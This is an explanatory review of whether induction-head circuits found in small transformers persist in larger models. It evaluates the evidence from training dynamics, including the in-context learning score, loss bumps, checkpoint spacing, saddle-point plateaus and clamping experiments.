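# Evidence from training that small-model circuits persist in larger transformers

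## The claim to be judged and the background it needs

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it gives a probability to each possible next token. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, of which a large model has billions. Nobody writes down the algorithm that the weights implement. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that algorithm, and they usually describe it in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation.

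This work has gone well for very small transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains from the weights how attention-only models with at most two layers make their predictions. Nobody can do the same for a model with dozens of layers and billions of weights. So anyone who studies circuits in small models to understand large ones needs some reason to think that the same circuits exist in both.

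In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used evidence from training to give a reason to think that small-model circuits persist in larger transformers. They followed models of many sizes from the start of training and found that all but the shallowest go through the same events early on. The simplest explanation, they suggested, is that the same mechanism forms in all of them.

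### What a transformer computes

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The model keeps one such vector per position and adds to it as the computation goes on. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a plain sum:

stream after layer L = token embedding + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

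Every component reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. That output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream vector x at each position by three weight matrices to get a query (q = W_Q x), a key (k = W_K x) and a value (v = W_V x). At position i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key at every position j up to i, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at i. W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, while W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what it writes once it attends there.

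The other component is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP layer. It processes each position separately, applying a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function, and a second matrix multiplication. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one number per vocabulary item, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Training reduces the loss, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Reducing the loss by one nat multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.7. During training, engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints (Olsson and colleagues call them "snapshots"). Researchers can later use these to measure when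 something appeared.

Attention-only models are interpretable because everything in them except the attention weights is linear. When the attention weights are held fixed, the logits are a sum of paths from input token to output token. Each path is a product of matrices that multiplies out to a table with one row and one column per vocabulary item. For a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, though each entry can be interpreted.

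In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found two kinds of content: statistics about which token follows which, and "skip-trigrams", rules by which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of a third. They could also identify mistakes by reading the weights. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay", because its weights store where to look separately from which token to promote.

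This method fails on MLP layers because a nonlinear function sits between their two matrices, so the matrices can't be multiplied together. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also exchange information with MLP layers, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that their method applies to less than the remaining third.

### An induction head on five tokens

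The most important circuit in the two-layer models joins two heads. If each word is one token, a good guess for the next token after "Vera Lind sang and Vera" is "Lind".

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It copies the earlier token's identity into a part of the stream that the current token's identity does not occupy. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from that part and its query at position 5 from the current token, "Vera".

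| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds there | Does the key match the query "Vera"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vera | nothing precedes it | no |
| 2 | Lind | "Vera" | yes |
| 3 | sang | "Lind" | no |
| 4 | and | "sang" | no |
| 5 | Vera | "and" | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2. Its OV circuit copies the token there, which raises the logit of "Lind". In general, when A appears again after an earlier A B, the head attends to that B and makes it more likely to be the next token. The rule holds for any A and B, so it works on strings of random tokens that never occurred in training.

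A later head uses K-composition when it builds its keys from what an earlier head wrote, and Q-composition when it builds its queries that way. Q-composition allows a different circuit to reach the same prediction. An earlier head can attend from the second "Vera" to the first and copy back its position number, and the induction head then adds one to that number and attends to position 2. Olsson and colleagues report signs of this variant in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The models they trained cannot use it, because those models never add position information to the stream.

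The small-model account is right in outline but incomplete. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested it in a comment published with the paper. He replaced the attention pattern of each head in a two-layer model with an idealised one, then measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this avoided. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and allowing for longer matches added another 10%, leaving about a quarter of that head's effect unexplained. Elhage and colleagues also had to correct their own account because a software error had hidden some composition between heads. Two of their induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even the reference case is a little more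 complicated than the five-token example.

A single layer cannot run this circuit. When its heads compute their scores, the stream at position 2 holds "Lind" and nothing about what came before. The score between positions 5 and 2 therefore depends only on "Vera" and "Lind", and would be the same if a different name were in position 1.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Suppose Alice holds k bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which. If Alice may send only a single message, it must contain at least k bits. Put Alice's bits into every second place of a sequence. Bob fills the places in between, with a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros elsewhere, and a last question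 mark ends the sequence. A model that solves the induction task outputs the wanted bit at the end, because that bit followed the earlier question mark. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the end is a weighted average in which every token's weight depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore compute her share of each average and send it to Bob, who adds the rest. With h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision, her message has on the order of h × m × p bits, so this product must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

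The theorem concerns how the required model size grows, and it does not by itself exclude induction in the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Those models have 12 heads and 768 dimensions for a context of 8,192 tokens, which is large enough to satisfy the bound. In practice, however, their standard one-layer models never formed induction heads.

### Two things called in-context learning

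Researchers use "in-context learning" for two phenomena. The first is few-shot task performance, where a prompt gives a few worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, and the model completes a new case without any change to its weights. The GPT-3 paper made this sense famous. The second is that models generally have lower loss on tokens late in a text than on early ones, because they have more context to predict from.

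Olsson and colleagues use the loss sense. Their in-context learning score is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. (They subtract the other way round and get a negative number, but a positive one is easier to follow.) They chose this score because it doesn't require selecting tasks, but they acknowledge that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour.

The two senses do not always apply together. Characters' names recur throughout a novel, so a model that repeats them well will show a large drop in loss without doing any task. A few-shot prompt may end before the 50th token, in which case the score leaves out whatever the model gained from the examples. Olsson and colleagues say that general loss correlates on average with performance on few-shot tasks, which is a much weaker claim than saying the two are the same. If their argument succeeds, it establishes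 something about falling loss, but any conclusion about few-shot performance needs separate evidence.

### The argument from small models to large ones

The main hypothesis of the 2022 paper is that induction heads, including "fuzzy" ones that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might supply most in-context learning in large transformers. Five of its six arguments rest on observations and experiments: induction heads and in-context learning appear together; a change in architecture that makes induction heads easier to form shifts when both appear; removing the heads from small models damages in-context learning; some heads in a large model that copy random text also translate or match abstract patterns; and the known mechanism could plausibly generalise to such tasks. Together they make a strong case for small models and a weaker one for large models. Argument 6 is needed to extend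 the small-model case to large models. Its steps are as follows.

1. In small transformers, above all those with attention only, induction heads produce most of the in-context learning.
2. Small and large models with more than one layer look alike in training. All go through a phase change, a short window early in training in which in-context learning rises abruptly and induction heads form. The rise has roughly the same size in all of them, about 0.4 nats once it is over. All trace similar paths in a PCA plot, a two-dimensional map of how a model's predictions shift during training.
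3. If the mechanism changed somewhere between small and large, at least one of these measurements should show it.
4. Therefore the mechanism is probably the same.

This is an inference to the simplest explanation, and it depends mostly on step 3. Olsson and colleagues ask, "why is there no visible sign of the change in all our measurements?" A measurement supports the inference only if a different mechanism would have changed its result. Otherwise, even exact agreement across model sizes adds nothing.

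The shared features are also less independent than they look in a list. The loss curve, the in-context learning score and the PCA path are all computed from each checkpoint's losses on the same 10,000 texts, so all three summarize the model's outputs. Only the induction-head score is measured inside the network, and it shows where heads attend on random tokens without identifying the circuit that makes them attend there.

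"The same mechanism" can also be read in three ways. The weakest reading is that large models contain heads that behave as induction heads. The second is that those heads work by the same circuit, in which a previous-token head feeds the keys. The strongest, and the one at issue in the 2022 paper, is that this circuit accounts for most of the in-context learning in a large model. The evidence for the weakest reading is good and does not depend on Argument 6. Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural definition to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidate heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. About the second reading, Barez and colleagues write that the mechanism grows more complex in models with more layers and MLPs while the core principle stays the same.

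Evidence from other circuits suggests that persistence across model sizes is a matter of degree. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that uses the importance of components in a small model to predict which components matter in a larger one. The predictions were partly successful across six tasks and two model families. They were best for a small step, from 1 to 3 billion parameters within the Llama-3 family, and got worse as the gap in size widened. A prediction could fail because the matching method is too crude, even if the mechanism has not changed. But the trend does not support assuming by default that mechanisms stay the same across sizes.

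Olsson and colleagues call the inference from small to large models a matter of judgment, and note that large models often behave very differently from small ones. The alternative explanation they find most compelling is that other kinds of composition between heads might form in the same period of training and contribute more in large models.

### The models and the grading of the evidence

The 2022 paper draws on 34 transformers, each trained once. Three series matter most for the argument. The rest are small models that the team trained on a books-only dataset, and small models with the modified architecture and their controls.

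| Series | Size | Checkpoints per model | Heads removed one by one? | Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Induction heads contribute most of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 1 to 6 layers | 200 | yes | strong, causal | strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | 1 to 6 layers | 200 | yes | strong, causal | medium, causal |
| Full-scale, with MLPs | 4 to 40 layers, 13 million to 13 billion parameters | 14 or 15 | no | medium, correlational and mechanistic | medium, correlational |

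The last two columns show how Olsson and colleagues grade their own evidence, based on the best argument available in each case. For Argument 6 alone, they enter only "analogy" under large models and leave the cells for small models empty.

The grades reflect which experiments the team had enough compute to run. Their strongest kind of evidence is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution at test time to see what the model loses. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, all on small models. The compute needed for a full set grows faster than the model does, because a larger model has more heads and each run takes more compute. The team estimates that it grows with the 1.33 power of the parameter count, so going from 13 million to 13 billion parameters multiplies it by about 10,000.

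Some features of the model set limit what agreement among the models can show. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order, so some of their similarities could come from the data. The books-only models went through the phase change in the same way, but they are evidence against this explanation only at small sizes. Each model was trained only once, so the variation between runs of the same model cannot be measured. The full-scale checkpoints lie at doubling intervals, so two events that fall between neighbouring checkpoints look simultaneous even if they were not.

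The set also includes no models above 13 billion parameters and no designs later than 2022. Barez and colleagues list changes to both attention and MLP layers in later models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, so applying the argument to a current frontier model requires extrapolating across architecture as well as size.

### What a judge has to check

Step 2 comes first, one measurement at a time. The first questions are whether the in-context learning score captures learning from context and whether equal scores at different model sizes mean equal ability. The bump in the loss needs its own explanation, because a loss that stalls and then drops may have causes unrelated to induction heads. To judge the evidence about the heads, one must know whether the test picks out the right ones and how closely the checkpoints can date their appearance. The PCA plots show only two dimensions, which may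 leave out most of what differs between models.

Step 3 is harder. It requires a reason to believe that models whose predictions develop alike also compute alike, and the pointer variant in GPT-2 already gives some reason for doubt. The judge then has to consider the rival explanation and look for other query and key composition circuits that form in the same window. The next step is to examine interventions on larger models and attempts to trace their circuits directly, which can test the conclusion without relying on resemblance. The judge can then say which of the three readings of "the same mechanism" the evidence supports, and up to what model size.

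## Measuring the sharp rise in in-context learning

The in-context learning score is cheap to compute for anyone who has the checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues picked 10,000 texts at random from the dataset, each 512 tokens long, and used the same 10,000 for every checkpoint of every model. They ran each checkpoint on all the texts and saved the loss on every token. Then they averaged over the texts, one position at a time. This gives 512 numbers per checkpoint: the mean loss on first tokens, the mean loss on second tokens, and so on. The score needs only two of them:

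in-context learning score = (mean loss at token 50) − (mean loss at token 500)

The paper's plots use the opposite sign, so a falling curve means improvement. It helps to check the sign before comparing plots from different papers.

The two positions, tokens 50 and 500, are somewhat arbitrary. Token 500 is near the end of the text, and the first 50 tokens are usually enough for a model to identify the language and the kind of document. The score therefore leaves out those easy early gains and measures how much the next 450 tokens of context improve the model's predictions.

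### What 0.4 nats means

In every model with more than one layer, the score is below 0.15 nats early in training. It climbs to about 0.4 nats in a window that the main text places between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stays there until training ends. In one-layer models, the score never rises much. Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final score forms inside the window, which implies that the score was 0.1 nats or less at the start of the window.

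A difference in loss is a ratio of probabilities. Since e^0.4 is about 1.49, a score of 0.4 means that the right token at position 500 typically gets 1.49 times the probability that the right token at position 50 gets. For a score of 0.15 the ratio is 1.16. ("Typically" here refers to the geometric mean, because the score averages logarithms.) The score contains no information about how good either prediction is, as two models with made-up losses show:

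| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score | Typical probability of the right token at 50 | At 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Strong model | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 6.1% | 9.1% |

The strong model predicts better at token 50 than the weak one does at token 500, yet their scores are equal.

A model's score can rise because its predictions got worse. When Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads from small attention-only models, the score rose for most heads other than the induction heads. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. Damaging the general knowledge raises the loss more on early tokens than on late ones, where the model can use the context instead. So a high score shows that the model predicts late tokens better than early ones, which could be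 because it uses context well or because it predicts badly without it.

### Does the rise depend on the choice of 50 and 500?

A score built on two arbitrary positions might jump for reasons specific to those positions, so Olsson and colleagues also plotted how fast the loss falls along the text at every position and checkpoint. They took the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the token's position, which measures how much the loss falls when the context grows by a fixed percentage. The logarithm suits this measurement because going from 50 to 100 tokens helps far more than going from 450 to 500.

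Integrating this derivative from position 50 to position 500 gives the score, apart from the sign. The context grows tenfold over that range, or about 3.3 doublings, so a score of 0.4 nats means that each doubling lowers the loss by 0.12 nats on average. A score of 0.15 nats means an average drop of less than 0.05 nats per doubling.

Before the window, the loss largely stops improving at around token 50, but after the window it keeps improving well beyond that point. The change covers the whole later part of the text, so other pairs of positions in that range would also show the rise. A pair such as 5 and 50 should show a smaller rise, because models already learn from the first 50 tokens before the window opens. The finding is best described as a change in how far back useful context reaches.

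### The bump in the loss curve

The same window is visible in the ordinary loss curve, which averages over all positions. Normally this curve is convex, meaning that it falls more and more slowly. In the window it steepens for a while and then flattens. Olsson and colleagues call this a bump, although the loss never goes up. They report that it is the only place where the curve is not convex, though they also list an unexplained loss spike in one six-layer model. In the small models, the bump is where the loss first separates from that of a one-layer model.

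"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that any change visible on the training loss curve must be widespread, because the curve averages over thousands of tokens. A model could learn arithmetic without visibly changing it. The paper compares predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel from before and after the window, and most of the differences are on repeated text. The last token of "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, became much easier to predict. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder, because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley" and the model now predicted "Dursley" again. An induction head would make exactly this mistake. The paper acknowledges that one paragraph is anecdotal evidence, but the error is more informative than the improvement because fewer mechanisms would produce it.

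A bump in the loss curve is not enough to show that induction heads have formed. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters and found a noticeable bump in its loss, although a one-layer model cannot implement the induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw no bump in their one-layer models. The difference may be due to details such as vocabulary size, which was 5,000 tokens in the first study and about 65,000 in the second. There are also several possible explanations, unrelated to induction, for why a loss stalls and then drops.

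The loss curves also differ by model size. If one ranks the models by how fast their loss is falling, the order by size reverses at the window. The paper describes the direction inconsistently, so only the reversal itself is reliable. Olsson and colleagues take the reversal as a further sign that the window matters. It also shows that large and small models go through the window somewhat differently.

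### Why a two-layer model scores as high as one with 13 billion parameters

The score is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, just after the window and at the end of training. Olsson and colleagues list this similarity between model sizes among their unexplained findings, because larger models are better at almost everything else.

The choice of token positions does not explain why the scores are so similar across models. Replacing the 500th token with the final token of the full context, number 8,192, and varying the earlier position still gave scores that differed only slightly between models. For some choices, the small models did slightly better.

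Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, loss falls by a similar amount over the rest of the text for models of all sizes. Large models may have learned enough about the world to identify the kind of text from a few words. The in-context learning score only measures improvement after token 50, so it misses nearly all of this early advantage.

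It is still unclear why the later gain should be equal across model sizes. A large model starts from a lower loss, and each further nat is presumably harder to gain, so gaining 0.4 nats may take more ability. But then greater ability and greater difficulty would have to cancel almost exactly at every size, and Olsson and colleagues do not know why they would. They suggest that the information a model gains from distant context may instead overlap little with what it can learn in other ways, so gaining it does not become harder as the model improves.

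If that suggestion is right, it weakens the inference from small models to large ones. The 0.4 nats would depend only on the text, as the amount of information that 450 more tokens of context provide about the next one. Any mechanism good enough to extract that information would get the same score, whether it was a pair of heads or something far more elaborate. One would therefore expect equal scores whether the models share a mechanism or use different ones that are all good enough.

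The same goes for the flat stretch after the window. The loss at token 50 keeps falling, so the model has to make its 0.4-nat improvement from an ever lower starting point, which may require new mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the window than for the end of training, although people usually want to understand fully trained models.

### Two dates for the same window

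The main text of Olsson and colleagues' paper places the sharp rise between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The technical details give a separate figure for the small models, which differs between the two published versions. The web version has "13 billion tokens", which is impossible because the small models trained on only about 10 billion. The PDF has "1-3 billion", so the web version has evidently lost a dash. The paper does not reconcile the PDF's range with the one in the main text.

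The difference matters because the training settings changed on a schedule. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, dropped at about 5 billion. If the window runs from 1 to 3 billion tokens, the learning-rate warm-up ended inside it. If it runs from 2.5 to 5 billion, the warm-up had already ended, but weight decay dropped at about the end of the window.

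Neither change is likely to have caused the rise, because the one-layer models were trained on the same schedule and showed no rise. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a two-layer model at a constant learning rate, and it still began to learn from context abruptly. The warm-up could still have affected when the rise happened.

Timing depends heavily on other settings too. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for what determines when induction heads appear. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence), and included models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. The other two settings predicted the number of training tokens closely, with a correlation of 0.986 between prediction and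 observation:

tokens until induction heads appear ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after about 1.55 times as many tokens. Earlier work on smaller models had already found them forming anywhere between 64 million and 2 billion tokens into training, so neither of the windows in the 2022 paper holds for every training run.

The models in the 2022 paper took in about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. With those values, the formula puts the rise at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, which is several times too early. Aoyama and colleagues trained no models with contexts longer than 2,048 tokens, and the warm-up may also have delayed the rise in the 2022 models.

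Still, the result weakens the shared window as evidence. Small and full-scale models in the 2022 paper had the same context size and, up to about 2 billion tokens, nearly the same number of tokens per update. If those settings largely determine the timing, we should expect models of every size to share a window, and the fact that they do gives no further reason to think that all of the rise in a large model comes from the circuit found in the small ones.

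### How many checkpoints fall inside the window

Each small model has 200 checkpoints, one every 50 updates, or about every 50 million tokens. About 40 of them fall between 1 and 3 billion tokens, which is enough to distinguish a sudden rise from a gradual one.

The full-scale models have checkpoints at doubling token counts, including about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one falls in the window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The two largest models have none there, because their updates took in more tokens after the 2.1 billion mark, which made the next checkpoint later. A rise that took 100 million tokens and one that took 2 billion could therefore produce the same points on the plot. The paper also plots the full-scale models on logarithmic axes, which make a slow rise look steeper.

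The full-scale data establish the level of the score before and after the window. They also show better than the small-model data that the later level lasts, because the full-scale models train past 130 billion tokens, while the small models stop at 10 billion, not long after the window closes. But the claim that large models improve *abruptly*, in the same sense as small ones, depends on the resemblance that Argument 6 is supposed to establish.

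Few public models have checkpoints early enough for outsiders to measure the sharp rise in in-context learning. The OLMo family, for example, has a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, and the first comes after 4 billion tokens of training. Aoyama and colleagues found only one public family, Pythia, with checkpoints early enough for their purpose. Anyone who wants to repeat the measurement on a new large model has to arrange before training starts to save closely spaced checkpoints over the first few billion tokens.

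The 2022 paper has no repeated runs, but some studies of small models do. Hoogland and colleagues trained their two-layer model five times, with different starting weights and batch orders, and found the same first four stages each time. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with three seeds and found little variation in when the heads appeared. The rise in small models is therefore not an accident of one run or one ordering of the data, but nobody has repeated the training at 13 billion parameters to check whether the same holds there.

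### Finding stages without the loss curve

To find stages in another way, Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex the model is at its current weights. The coefficient is lower when small changes to the weights have less effect on the loss.

In a model with three weights, if the loss rises with the square of each weight's displacement, each weight contributes 1/2 and the coefficient is 3/2. A weight that does not affect the loss contributes nothing. If the loss rises with the fourth power of a weight's displacement, so that small changes hardly affect the loss, that weight contributes 1/4. The steepness of the rise does not change the contribution, so a loss of 10w² gives the same 1/2 as a loss of w².

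No one can work this out exactly for a real network, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate it by sampling. From a checkpoint w*, they take many small, noisy training steps, with an extra term that pulls the weights back towards w*. They then compare the average loss at the places visited with the loss at the start:

estimated coefficient = nβ × (average loss near w* − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of data samples and β sets how strongly the loss guides the wandering. If most nearby weights do about as well as w*, the difference is small and so is the estimate.

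They repeated this for checkpoints throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only model with 3.4 million parameters. They smoothed the resulting curve and marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they used other measurements to find out what the model had learned in each stage.

| Updates | Change in loss (nats) | Change in coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
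| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common longer sequences, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | induction heads form and the in-context learning score improves |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | no significant change found |

The rise in in-context learning again coincides with the formation of induction heads. It occurs between roughly 0.85 and 1.7 billion training tokens, earlier than the main window in the 2022 paper.

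The loss curve does not clearly show these boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues contrast it with the loss curve of a second model, trained on linear regression, where two of the boundaries are easy to see. The stage from 6,500 to 8,500 updates is the easiest to miss. The loss falls by only 0.18 nats, while the coefficient goes down, as if the model were becoming simpler, and the first half of the induction circuit forms. They do not know why the coefficient falls. It fell similarly in their one-layer model between updates 400 and 900, so a drop does not by itself show that previous-token heads are forming.

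The method has its own weaknesses. In theory the coefficient is defined only where the loss is at a local minimum, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. The estimates are stable in practice, but nobody has explained why. The stage boundaries also depend on how closely the checkpoints are spaced, how much the curve is smoothed, and how flat a stretch must be to count. In three of the five runs, the last stage split into further stages. Estimating the coefficient across all checkpoints took about 200 GPU hours, for a model that takes about 6 to train. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other transformers go through the same stages, and they tested no large language models, so their result cannot be used to extend the comparison across sizes.

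The induction circuit forms gradually. Its heads begin to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in where those heads attend. This happens at least 2,000 updates, or about 200 million tokens, before the stage in which the in-context learning score improves. A sharp rise in the score therefore shows when the circuit began to improve predictions, which may be long after it began to form.

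## Why the loss stalls and then drops

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. A weight that makes no difference on its own hardly moves, which is a problem for any circuit with several parts. A previous-token head contributes to induction only if a later head uses what it writes, and the later head can find the right token only if the earlier one has written something useful. Early in training neither part exists, so improving one alone barely lowers the loss, and both gradients are close to zero. The parts still grow a little, and as each one grows it increases the gradient on the other. Growth speeds up until the circuit works, so the loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops quickly.

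### A toy calculation

Two weights are enough to illustrate this. Suppose a model has only the weights a and b, and the loss is lowest when their product is 1:

loss = ½(1 − ab)²

The downhill push on a is b(1 − ab), so when b is close to zero, a barely moves, and the same holds the other way round. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = a² changes with training time t according to

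du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes the spread of an epidemic. Growth is proportional to u while u is small and levels off as u approaches 1. With a third weight, the gradient for each weight depends on the product of the other two, which is even smaller when the weights are small.

| Weights that must multiply to 1 | Starting value of each | Time until the product reaches one half | Time for the product to climb from 0.1 to 0.9 |
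|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 999 | 2.0 |

The climb takes about as long with one weight as with three, but the plateau before it varies in length. The drop looks sudden only in comparison with that plateau. Making the starting value ten times smaller adds 2.3 units of time to the plateau with two weights and makes it ten times longer with three.

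The parts also make progress that barely shows in the loss. In the two-weight case starting from 0.01, both weights grow tenfold in the first 2.3 units of time, half the time to the midpoint, while the loss falls only from 0.4999 to 0.490. Hoogland and colleagues saw something similar in their small language model, where the heads of the induction circuit began to use the same part of the residual stream well before the in-context learning score improved.

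If b is fixed at 1 from the start, then a approaches 1 at a steadily decreasing rate and there is no plateau. This suggests testing real circuits by supplying one part ready-made and seeing whether the plateau shrinks.

### Plateaus as saddle points

When both toy weights are exactly zero, both gradients are zero too, although the loss would fall if the weights grew together. This is a saddle point, and training that starts near one takes a long time to leave.

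Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) showed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that saddle points of this kind exist in a wide range of networks. One arises when a network with a single unit (a neuron, convolutional kernel or attention head) has been trained until it can improve no further, and a second unit is added with all its weights at zero. The larger network computes the same function as before, and all its gradients are still zero, even though a working second unit would lower the loss. The loss plateaus while the new unit's weights grow from near zero. Training can pass several such saddle points in a row, adding one or a few effective units each time.

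These points provably exist, but the claim that training moves from one to the next rests partly on heuristic arguments. Zhang and colleagues work out these arguments in detail for two-layer networks, including one with a simplified form of attention. They also point out that the same architectures can learn smoothly from a different initialisation, and that the data affect the number and length of the plateaus. A smooth loss curve therefore does not show that a model lacks a multi-part circuit.

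### Supplying parts of the induction circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran the test on real induction circuits. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with eight heads per layer, on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model has to label the third image. Which label goes with which image changes at random from one sequence to the next, so the model has to find the answer in the context.

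The loss first stayed at 0.69 nats and accuracy at about 50%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possible labels. The model had learned to narrow the answer to the two labels in the sequence but not to pick the correct one. Then the loss fell almost to zero, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label.

Singh and colleagues used a technique they call clamping to find out what had slowed the model's learning. Throughout training, they overwrote some of the model's activations (its intermediate results) with ideal values, so that one part of the circuit worked perfectly from the start and the model only had to learn the rest. They did this with a single active head in the second layer.

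| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| where one previous-token head attends | everything else | much the same |
| all the work of the first layer | matching and copying | much sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| copying | first layer and matching | short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
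| first layer and copying | matching | nearly smooth decline |
| first layer and matching | copying | smooth decline |

From these results, the paper identifies three interacting parts: the first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second layer matches queries to keys, and the label is copied to the output. Researchers had often assumed that copying the label was easy to learn.

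The three parts respond to the data differently. Adding image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop in loss, so the part that determines its timing can differ between datasets. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

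The experiment also exposes a weakness in measurements on saved checkpoints. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary training run, gave each one a perfect matching operation, and measured the remaining loss, which should track how well the model had learned to copy. That loss dropped abruptly, although it declines smoothly when the model learns copying alone. In ordinary training, learning to copy brings little benefit until the other parts exist, so it is delayed along with them. Checkpoints can show that several parts improved together, but not which part was delaying the others. All of Olsson and colleagues' evidence about large models comes from checkpoints.

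Ablation can also mislead. All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree, but removing any one of them had almost no effect, except that removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. With only the strongest head left in that layer, the model still scored about 98%. The other heads were redundant at the end of training, but they had sped up learning.

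### Partial solutions during the plateau

The 50% accuracy in that experiment is typical of a plateau. The model has often found a simpler method that partly solves the task.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each training sequence had 100 symbols and came from a new chain, usually with two or three possible symbols. To predict well, a model has to look at what followed the current symbol earlier in the same sequence. If the current symbol is i, and there are k symbols in total, the best estimate of the probability that j comes next is

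(times j followed i + 1) / (times anything followed i + k)

For example, if a sequence uses only two symbols, and "2" followed six of the eight earlier occurrences of the current symbol, the estimated probability that "2" comes next is 7/10. A two-layer transformer can compute this with what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head, which attends to all eight successors at once. A cruder method ignores the current symbol and counts how often each symbol occurs in the sequence.

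The two-layer attention-only models began by giving every symbol the same probability. They soon moved to the cruder method, stayed close to it for a long time, and then improved quickly until their loss was near the best possible. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages at somewhat different times. One-layer models never got past the cruder method, even with eight times as much training. When each symbol depended on the two before it, a larger model went through four stages, starting with equal probabilities and then using single symbols, pairs, and finally triples.

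Edelman and colleagues then changed the training data so that the overall frequency of each symbol carried no information. With no cruder, frequency-based method to learn, models reached the full solution faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Learning the cruder method first therefore seems to have delayed the full solution.

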